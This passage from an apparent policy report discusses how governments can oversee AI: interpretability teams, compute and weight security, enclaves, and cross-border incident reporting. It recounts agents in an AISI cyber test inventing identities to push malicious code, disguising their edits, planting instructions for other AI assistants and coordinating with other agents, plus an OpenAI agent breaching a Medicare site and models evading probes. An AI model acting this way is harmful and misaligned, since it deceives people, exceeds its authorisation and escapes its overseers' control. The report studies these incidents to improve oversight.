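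A small team that can check other people's work is the best choice for most governments that can already afford a testing institute. If each researcher costs £250,000 a year, including pay, overheads and modest computing, a team of five would cost £1.25 million, or about 2 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. A team of 30 would cost £7.5 million, about 11 per cent, and more if it trained large dictionaries. The cost per researcher is illustrative, but even if it were double, the small team would take only about 4 per cent of the budget.

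Recruiting five researchers is harder than funding their posts. Companies offer higher salaries, and AISI has overcome this partly because its staff can work on frontier models before release. A smaller institute cannot promise that access, but it could hire capable machine-learning engineers and statisticians and let them learn the field, since checking a result takes less originality than inventing a method. It should not depend on one person, who may leave and whose mistakes nobody else would catch.

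### What an informed customer has to know

Britain's nuclear regulator expects a company that uses contractors to remain an "intelligent customer", meaning that it can specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. The same standard is suitable for AI. The government's researchers must be able to tell whether a developer's probe supports the developer's claim, but they do not have to build the best probe themselves.

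A developer might say that its probe catches 95 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, then 100,000 conversations include 100 dangerous ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. The probe may still be useful as a first filter, but an official who knew only the two percentages might expect nearly every alarm to be real.

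The team should also ask whether anyone tested the probe on situations unlike its training examples, and whether a much simpler method would do as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes comparisons of this kind on open-weight models. It uses individual neurons, the basic units inside a model, which need no labelled examples or separate dictionary. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The team should find out whether the developer trained its model against the probe, because a model can learn to avoid a detector without behaving any better.

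Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cyber knowledge seemed to hide it instead. The difference matters for open-weight models, because users can alter a model after downloading it and might recover the hidden knowledge. Before a ministry accepts a company's assurance that such a model is safe to release, someone on the government's side has to know to ask whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

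Officials can learn these skills without permission from any company or foreign government. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, with public code and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. At two bytes for each of its 27 billion parameters, that model takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end AI chip. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters, so it makes sense to learn on a smaller model.

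As a useful exercise, half the team could train a hidden behaviour into an open model and the other half could try to find it. The team could apply the same skills to closed models, but it would need new probes for each one because each model represents information in its own way. It could fit these when it got access, or persuade the developer to do so under supervision.

### Applying the five questions

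The most important consideration is whether a government can check the interpretability results it buys. If somebody reads the transcripts of an ordinary test, a minister can often see that it has gone wrong, but a false pattern in a model's activations may look as persuasive as a real one. Only people who have worked with interpretability methods are likely to notice the error, which is a good reason for a government to employ a few of them.

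Suppliers can refuse to give a government white-box access to their models, and hiring more researchers would not change that. A government should therefore seek firm access before it pays for a large group of interpretability researchers. Such a group is easier to justify once the government has that access and an established institute.

A government could probably rebuild basic interpretability skills faster than a full testing institute, because the software and practice models are free. Experience takes longer to rebuild, and an investigation after a serious incident could not wait for it. A small permanent team could start investigating at once and show outside experts what to look for.

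Most interpretability work does not require classified information, though it often requires the developer's confidential information. A probe that tests a model for knowledge of weapons is an exception, because someone has to label the training examples, and the correct labels may be classified. Officials with security clearances would have to do that labeling in-house, even if a company trained the probe.

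Like other testing, examining a model's activations is not an exercise of public authority. But an official who has to decide whether to restrict the model should be able to ask someone who does not work for the developer how strong the evidence is.

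## Which computing facilities must be under national control?

A government doesn't always have to own the computers that its testers and interpretability researchers use. Anyone with permission can query a developer's model from a laptop. Studying a closed model's internals on government premises would require a copy of its weights, and someone who stole that copy could run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

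### Four uses of computers

Governments that oversee AI use computers in four main ways, which differ in cost and risk. Accelerators are the specialised chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, that do the arithmetic for large models.

| Use | Who controls the machines | What can leak | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a developer's model over the internet | The developer or its cloud provider | The government's questions | Office computers, plus the developer's fees |
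| Running an open-weight model | The government or a firm it hires | The government's questions and results, if someone breaks in | 8 to 64 accelerators for the largest models |
| Hosting a closed model's weights | The government, on the developer's terms | The weights | Similar hardware, with much stricter security |
| Testing dangerous abilities in isolation | The government or a cleared contractor | Secret test material, and harmful actions by the model | A few servers for the simulated targets, plus machines to run the model |

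Most testing of closed models falls under the first use, and a national data centre would help little with it because the models aren't hosted there. The developer can normally read the test questions. That matters a great deal when a test is based on the real layout of a power station's network, though hardly at all when it is on a public web browser.

Isolated testing is difficult when a model runs in one place and its actions are carried out in another. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual method. When the model issues a command, the tester's software runs it in a sandbox, an environment separated from other systems, and returns the result. The model may be on the developer's servers in another country. A tester therefore cannot completely disconnect a test of a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Without them, the tester can only limit the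 connection to carrying the model's text. With an open-weight model, the tester can disconnect the whole facility from outside networks.

### How many chips does a large open model need?

Moonshot released most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each one. That gives a minimum of:

*2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes*

The released files total about 1.56 terabytes, partly because some of the parameters use 16 bits. AMD's MI355X, a current accelerator, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the files. These chips come in servers of eight, with 2.3 terabytes in total. That leaves about 0.7 terabytes for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of each task and the number of tasks running at once. AMD says that one such server can run the model. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each would have 1.54 terabytes,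 slightly too little for the files, so a tester would need a second server.

The hardware needed depends heavily on precision, and also on the number of users. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least 20 of the AMD chips, or three servers. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use and has not published a minimum. A testing institute doesn't have thousands of customers, but it runs many long attempts in parallel, so it would probably want more than one server. Each server is likely to cost several hundred thousand pounds, which even a small institute could afford.

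Training takes far more computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, on accelerators that each average 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the MI355X's top speed at 16-bit precision. The developer would need about 13,000 accelerators to finish in 90 days, and a single server with eight accelerators would take almost 400 years. The experiments and failed runs that come first also need computing power.

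### AISI's incident in July 2026

Owning the machines also creates a danger, as AISI found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation that compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack, with an existing one. AISI did 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters and let the models use the open internet to download tools, as it usually does in cyber tests.

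Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

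Agents also sent people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to pick up. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed that a test machine had begun sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it in a protected environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

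Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, or about one in five. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent once agents had started to reuse each other's accounts.

The agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open, not by breaking out of the sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some faulty task instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet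 or to leave real people alone. Its later replay of the incident suggests that such an instruction would have helped considerably but not solved the problem completely.

AISI was generally careful about containment, and its staff had thought hard about what an agent might do to a sandbox. In March it published a test of whether agents can escape from sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a member of staff and a timeline of some of the institute's research. But the staff had thought too little about what an agent might do through a connection they had given it.

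### The rebuilt test environment

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several of its teams had spent the weeks since the pause making changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency.

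The institute said it had made the three changes it promised. It tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the rules. It also redesigned the tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI called these changes the first phase.

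The pause lasted about two months. The American order in June kept Fable 5 from foreign users for less than three weeks, and AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days. AISI therefore lost more time on its most dangerous cyber tests because of its own accident than because of either decision in Washington, although its other work continued. When a finance ministry estimates how many days could be lost if a foreign supplier fails, it should also include the days a national facility might have to close.

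In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts say the most capable models may need "air-gapped" test sites, which have no connection to outside networks. OpenAI's models had got past ordinary network restrictions in July and compromised four services. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain it. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

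An air gap would have prevented AISI's incident, but it can make tests less realistic. A model that cannot download a common hacking tool may look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. Testers can partly fix this by copying popular tools and websites into the facility in advance. An air-gapped facility also cannot test closed models that run on the developer's servers. A reasonable compromise is to use air-gapped machines for open-weight models and the few closed models whose weights a government can get, and a tightly filtered connection for everything else.

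A test facility is therefore a hazard, like a laboratory for dangerous viruses, and somebody outside it should check its safety. In July, AISI decided for itself how much risk to take. The NCSC's help in the autumn was a step towards outside scrutiny, and AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident. A firmer arrangement would require the NCSC's approval before any test that combines weakened safeguards with internet access. This would delay some tests, but seldom by as much as two months.

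The facility also needs continual rebuilding because new models can outgrow its tests. In early December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the most difficult range AISI had ever built. If the budget covered a one-time purchase of servers but no new ranges, the secure site would soon have no useful tests to run.

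### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, to which AISI has priority access. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, its largest machine when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so Kimi K3 would fit on about 24 of them, less than half a per cent of the machine, with some room to spare. The model would run more slowly than on newer chips, which can calculate directly in the four-bit format. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Isambard-AI for roughly a year and a half.

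The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, according to techUK's *DSIT Announces Expanding the AI Research Resource*. DSIT, the technology department, has also asked organisations whether they could host another supercomputer. Running open models for oversight will use a very small part of this capacity, so Britain already has enough public computing for it.

It is less certain that AISI has the right kind of computing. Universities run these machines for hundreds of outside users, and priority access lets AISI run its jobs sooner but doesn't give it control of the building or the network. This is good enough for studying an open model's activations, but not for running a classified test or testing an agent that may attack whatever it can reach. For those, AISI would need a separate section of a public machine, with its own network and vetted staff, or a smaller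 machine somewhere else.

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) asked companies and universities how to protect the computers that run advanced AI. It listed the risks of theft of model weights, compromise of sensitive data, tampering with a system's behaviour and harmful actions by AI agents. DSIT, AISI and the NCSC have a joint research programme on these problems. It may cover eight areas, including controlled links between secret and ordinary networks, ways to prove which weights a machine is running, and monitoring of the fast connections between chips.

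The document was a request for information that offered no funding, and it asked respondents whether their ideas were concepts, prototypes or ready to use. The government evidently did not think it could buy what it needed off the shelf. The government also wanted to make Britain a trusted place for companies to develop AI, so the programme may improve security at commercial data centres before it produces anything for testers.

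### Should a government hold a closed model's weights?

Anyone who hosts a closed model must protect it from people with a strong reason to steal it. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest, SL1, should stop amateurs, and the highest, SL5, should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which describes the highest security level, places machines that need direct access to the weights in an air-gapped network within one building, called a weight enclave. These machines run only authorised software. Enclaves in different buildings may not share a network link. A strict limit on outgoing data slows theft, and anyone moving more data than the limit allows must carry it out on encrypted physical media.

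The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. At one megabit a second, a thief would need nearly five months to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, while the same connection could carry tens of thousands of words of answers every second. But interpretability researchers who record terabytes of activations could not send them out through such a connection either, so under the standard they work inside the enclave.

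American agencies have used closed models in classified settings. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested one of Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment to see whether it revealed dangerous nuclear information. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos wanted the model for research rather than oversight, but the agreement shows that a developer will sometimes put its weights on a government's machine. However, OpenAI was dealing with its own government, and with a laboratory that had guarded nuclear secrets for 80 years.

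A dependent state would find it much harder to get such an agreement. Sending weights abroad is far closer to an ordinary export than letting a foreigner use a model online, so the US government would have firmer legal grounds to block it. The developer would also worry that its weights could leak from one more place. Everyone else should worry about this too, because an attacker who stole the weights from a small institute would get the same model as one who stole them from the developer.

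The one advantage of hosting is that nobody abroad could switch off the government's copy of the model. But the developer would release a new model within months, and the government would have to negotiate again to host it. Most states would do better to spend the money on sending researchers to work inside the developer's secure facility, even though an order like June's could shut them out.

### Allied data centres and rented clouds

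A government that doesn't want to build a facility can use someone else's. An allied data centre can supply machines that a small state lacks, and keeps working if a fire or a cyber-attack closes the site at home. But the ally's ministers may want the machines for themselves in a crisis that affects both countries.

A treaty can reduce this risk. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections like those of an embassy. A similar agreement for AI testing could bar the host from entering the site or reading the data, though the site would still depend on the host for electricity. The two governments would also have to settle who is responsible if an AI agent attacks someone from the site.

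Renting from a commercial cloud is quicker. An institute can have eight accelerators within hours if they are available, and return them when the test ends. But most of the large providers are American. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's approval. He added that this had never happened.

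This risk is tolerable for routine tests of open models, since a foreign official who read the results would learn little of value. A more serious risk is that the provider could be ordered to stop serving a customer. A government can prepare for that cheaply by keeping its own copies of the model, test software and results, ready to load onto machines rented from a provider outside the United States.

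### Testing without seeing the weights

*Confidential computing*, a newer method, might let testers and developers use the same machine without completely trusting each other. It protects data even while a computer is processing it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes its main parts, which are encrypted memory, strict limits on what can enter or leave the protected area, and "attestation", or proof of which program is running. The protected area is inside the chip and is also called an enclave.

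In a test, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature, and only then sends the encrypted questions. The chip decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the model and encrypts the answers for the evaluator. If everything works, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights.

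*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first pilot of this kind to use a company's closed model and another organisation's secret test. Its contributors came from Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model, on an Nvidia H100 chip and tested the model on part of a private set of safety questions.

The pilot shows that the method works, at least for a small model on a single chip. For a larger model, the protection would have to cover many chips and the links between them. The extra computing need not be a problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements showing that encrypting the link between a computer's main processor and its accelerator slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

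The main weakness of these systems is hardware tampering. According to the same survey, chip makers have kept them fast partly by giving up protection against it. Users therefore have to trust whoever runs the building as well as whoever made the chip. In the pilot, the chip was in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper with the machine that hid their questions from Google. That is acceptable for ordinary safety questions, but a government with a classified test should want the machine in a building that neither side controls alone, with inspectors from both.

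Huawei's testers never managed to prove that the code they examined was the code customers used, and attestation could also help with this problem. A developer could show that the enclave was running a particular set of weights and, by using the same technology in its commercial data centres, that customers were getting the same set. Testers would still have to check the filters and instructions around the model, because a developer can change those without changing the weights.

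| Substitute | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied data centre | A shortage of machines, or an accident at home | The ally's own orders and its needs in a crisis |
| Rented cloud | High initial costs and long delays | Data demands and orders from the provider's government |
| Hardware enclave | The developer reading the questions, or the tester copying the weights | Physical tampering, flaws in the chip, and a developer that withdraws the model |

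### The chips are still foreign

A national facility would also depend on foreign suppliers. American companies design most advanced accelerators, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them using Dutch machines, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Eighteen allies, including Britain, were exempt, but Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

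Foreign chips are a less urgent worry than foreign models, because installed chips keep working after an export ban. The owner would lose repairs, software updates and eventually replacements, but a government would have a few years to adjust, rather than the few hours it would have after losing access to a foreign model. It can extend this time by keeping spare parts and making sure its machines can run without contacting the manufacturer. Enclaves are more exposed, because their proofs rely on the manufacturer's keys, and a government has no practical way to check that nobody else has a copy.

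### Applying the five questions

A supplier can cut off online queries or refuse to hand over closed weights even if the government owns the machines, so for these uses the government should focus on access agreements. Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, suppliers can withhold only the machines to run it on, and these are fairly easy to replace if providers in several countries will rent them out.

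A secure building takes much longer to replace than a rented server. A government would have to find a site, vet the staff, build the ranges and get security officials to approve the result. AISI needed about two months just to improve a facility it already had. A government that uses a foreign facility also cannot easily confirm that the host has kept no copy of its test questions.

The strongest reason for national control is secrecy, because tests with secret content need isolated machines inside the country. A cleared domestic contractor can run the machines, since doing so involves no exercise of public authority. But an official should decide whether a dangerous test goes ahead, because people outside the facility bear part of the risk.

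This suggests that a country like Britain needs one small isolated site with perhaps 16 to 64 accelerators, enough to run the largest open models and carry out secret tests. A country with few such secrets could instead rent machines to run open models, but it should then leave the most dangerous tests to an ally that can contain them.

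## Who responds when an AI system causes harm across a border?

When an AI system causes harm, someone has to detect the harm, notify the people who can act, contain the system, investigate the cause and repair the damage. If the victim and the developer are in different countries, two governments may be involved. The table shows what each party can do.

| | Victim | Victim's government | Developer | Developer's government |
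|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Sees odd activity on its own machines | Can connect reports from several victims | Can see what a closed model did, if it looks | Knows mainly what the developer reports |
| **Notification** | Tells its cyber agency | Warns other possible victims | Tells the victim and governments | Can pass the warning to allies |
| **Containment** | Blocks the connection or goes offline | Can order domestic networks to disconnect | Stops the agent or switches off the model | Can order the developer to do so |
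| **Investigation** | Has the server logs | Has forensic experts and police powers | Has the agent's transcripts and the model | Can demand the developer's records |
| **Repair** | Fixes the flaw and restores data | Checks similar systems elsewhere | Corrects the model or its test environment | Can make a fix a condition of release |

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then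 found a way to make the Medicare server run its instructions without a password, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
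| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government, having made the breach public, sets the terms of a review |

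News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the news on. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after an intrusion in July. The company said it delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

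The Australian delay was shorter but easier to avoid. Services Australia has a security centre that operates day and night, but OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email. The agency started repairs within four days of receiving it but took 12 days to contact OpenAI.

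OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to report. Its agents had also broken into systems at a New South Wales crime statistics office and the Victorian health department. The company at first thought the attempt on the national health institute fell below its threshold for disclosure, because the activity looked like ordinary public access. On 2 October it disclosed a hack of another Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

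The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* briefly describes a non-public model that misbehaved during an internet research task. The department published the review's 18 recommendations in November but not its findings. The government ordered departments to check their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

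Australia could have prevented the breach by fixing the flaw in the website, which would also have protected the site from human attackers. Testing OpenAI's products would not have prevented it, because the model involved was not on sale.

### Who noticed the other incidents?

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. The news agency Reuters uncovered another case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this in September after the investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

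American agencies have not learned of incidents sooner than foreign ones. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the department processed none of them and that no agency's systems were compromised. The department learned of the first application about five months after it was submitted, whereas Services Australia heard from OpenAI in less than three months.

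The next day Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems, according to Aydogan. An organisation could not tell from the report whether it was affected, so it depended on Anthropic to contact it directly. Anthropic told the White House's AI task force that the activity had stopped.

The developers had records of what their agents did but did not examine them in time, which suggests that the border was not the main problem. They can do better when they monitor how their systems are used. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. That group was a customer misusing a product, and companies seem to have monitored customers more closely than their own experiments. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught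 the Australian activity and alerted staff at once.

### Who can stop the model?

Whoever runs an agent can stop it. AISI ended its runaway tests in July within about an hour of an alert because it controlled the machines. When a customer runs an agent on a closed model, the developer can also stop it by closing the account or switching off the model for everyone. Anthropic switched off a model for everyone within hours of the American order in June.

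A foreign government can protect only its own side of the connection, by blocking the agent's internet addresses or taking a website offline, and the agent may then move on to another target. To stop the agent itself, officials have to reach someone at the developer who has the authority to act. In the Medicare case, the breach was already over by the time Australia heard about it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot help when a copy run by someone else causes harm. Suppose someone uses a copy of Kimi K3 on rented machines in another country to attack a hospital. The cloud company can shut down those machines, and police there can seize them, but neither Moonshot, the model's developer, nor the Chinese government can disable the other copies. Moonshot also cannot supply a transcript, because the model's activity never passed through its servers.

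Open-weight models can cause accidents as well. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns users that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to set explicit limits. This makes thousands of users responsible for containment, and some of them will not read the advice. None of the incidents above involved an open-weight model, so they don't show how well governments would cope with one. The main defence would be to patch every exposed network against the flaws that the model exploits.

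### Whom must a developer tell?

On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build the reporting system. The task force formally began work on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

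The legal basis for the American requirement is therefore unclear. Companies may still obey it, since the government showed in June how quickly it could restrict a company's models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports to the state's emergency services office.

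| | United States | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to report** | Security incidents and rogue behaviour | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| **Deadline** | No published number of days | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
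| **Maximum penalty** | None stated | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| **Who receives the report** | The US government | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state emergency services office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

The EU's rule requires an American company to report to an authority outside the United States. But none of the three rules expressly requires a company to tell the government of whichever country its model has harmed. California's office may pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

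The Medicare breach would probably not have met California's definition, because nobody was hurt. It is also doubtful that the European rules would have covered it, since the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU. If a broader rule had required OpenAI to tell Australia within 15 days of recording the breach, the email would have arrived at least two weeks earlier. With a five-day limit, which the EU's code sets for serious cyber-security breaches, it would have arrived at least 24 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both are counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A reporting law therefore also needs a duty to monitor agents.

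Australia was already planning to make AI companies report "rogue" incidents before its prime minister's office knew about the OpenAI agent breach. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described this duty as part of proposed national standards for AI companies and data centres. In November the government promised an AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the recommendations it accepted only ask officials to "consider" mandatory reporting. They create no duty and set no start date, according to *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

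OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. The inquiry wanted to go further and put independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They might have shortened the 54 days if they had been free to search the company's records and call the Australian government.

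### What does AI add to a cyber agency's work?

National cyber agencies already take reports from victims, help them find out how an intruder got in, and warn other organisations. They exchange technical details with foreign agencies, often within hours. Much of this works just as well when the intruder is an AI agent, since a flaw in a website needs the same repair whether a person or an AI found it.

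A human intruder rarely leaves a record of what they did and why, but an AI agent's transcript may include every command and some of the reasoning behind it. This could make AI incidents unusually easy to explain. But the developer owns the transcript, may regard parts of it as a trade secret and may delete it after a while. An agency should therefore ask the developer at once to preserve the transcript, and should compare it with the victim's logs.

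If an agent runs on an open-weight model, or its developer is unknown, investigators have to start with the victim's machines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the tools for identifying agents and tracing their actions as underdeveloped. An agency that sees an attack may not be able to tell whether there is a company to call, or which one.

Investigators also need to know which version of the model was running, because another version may behave differently when they try to reproduce the incident. The developer may have changed or retired the original by the time they ask. The Medicare agent ran on a model that Australian officials could not have bought, so they would have needed OpenAI's help to reproduce anything it did.

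Speed is another difficulty. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) adds that attackers may develop working attacks within hours and target many victims at once. An inbox that staff read once a day is too slow for such attacks. However, Woodward and Rogoyski cite the British cyber agency's observation that the models of early 2026 were fairly noisy when attacking, which makes them easier to detect.

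Some of these incidents have no attacker. Computer crime laws usually require the prosecution to show that a person meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to hack Medicare. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one of the Australian recommendations is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

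When an AI system causes harm without an attacker, the government can ask the responsible company for help. The company in this case emailed Services Australia, which a hostile intelligence service would not have done. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants criminal liability for the people in charge because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Harsh penalties could put this cooperation at risk, however, because a company that expects prosecution will consult its lawyers before it calls the victim. The Australian review also suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The law could combine penalties with this protection by punishing late reports and protecting prompt ones, but that distinction will be hard to draft.

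### Plans for losing control

An incident would be worse if the developer could not stop its own system, for instance because the system had copied itself onto other people's machines. Few governments have published plans for this. In its passage on preparing for AI incidents, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* refers to the national crisis management framework, which covers emergencies of every kind. That is a sensible place to start, since the country would need the same ministers and emergency services whatever caused the failure. But the framework helps only once somebody recognises a crisis. It already existed in September, and the news still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

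In 2024 the American cyber agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies on cyber incidents involving AI, a narrower problem than a system that nobody can switch off. In 2025 the research institute RAND urged governments to agree on what counts as loss of control and to prepare ways to detect and contain it.

A useful exercise could be much simpler than a simulated catastrophe. The organisers could send a warning to a junior official at 2.42 in the morning, when OpenAI's email arrived, and time how long it takes someone with authority to reach the developer. They could then ask a hospital to disconnect a widely used model for an hour and see what stops working. Both tests would probably uncover faults that a discussion among ministers would miss.

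### Can an ally's team respond instead?

A government has good reasons to rely on an ally for the specialised parts of an investigation. Serious AI incidents are still rare enough that a small country's experts would get little practice. An institute such as AISI may already have tested the model and know people at the company. The developer's government can get records that a foreign one cannot, and might share what it finds, as the Five Eyes agencies do with cyber threats.

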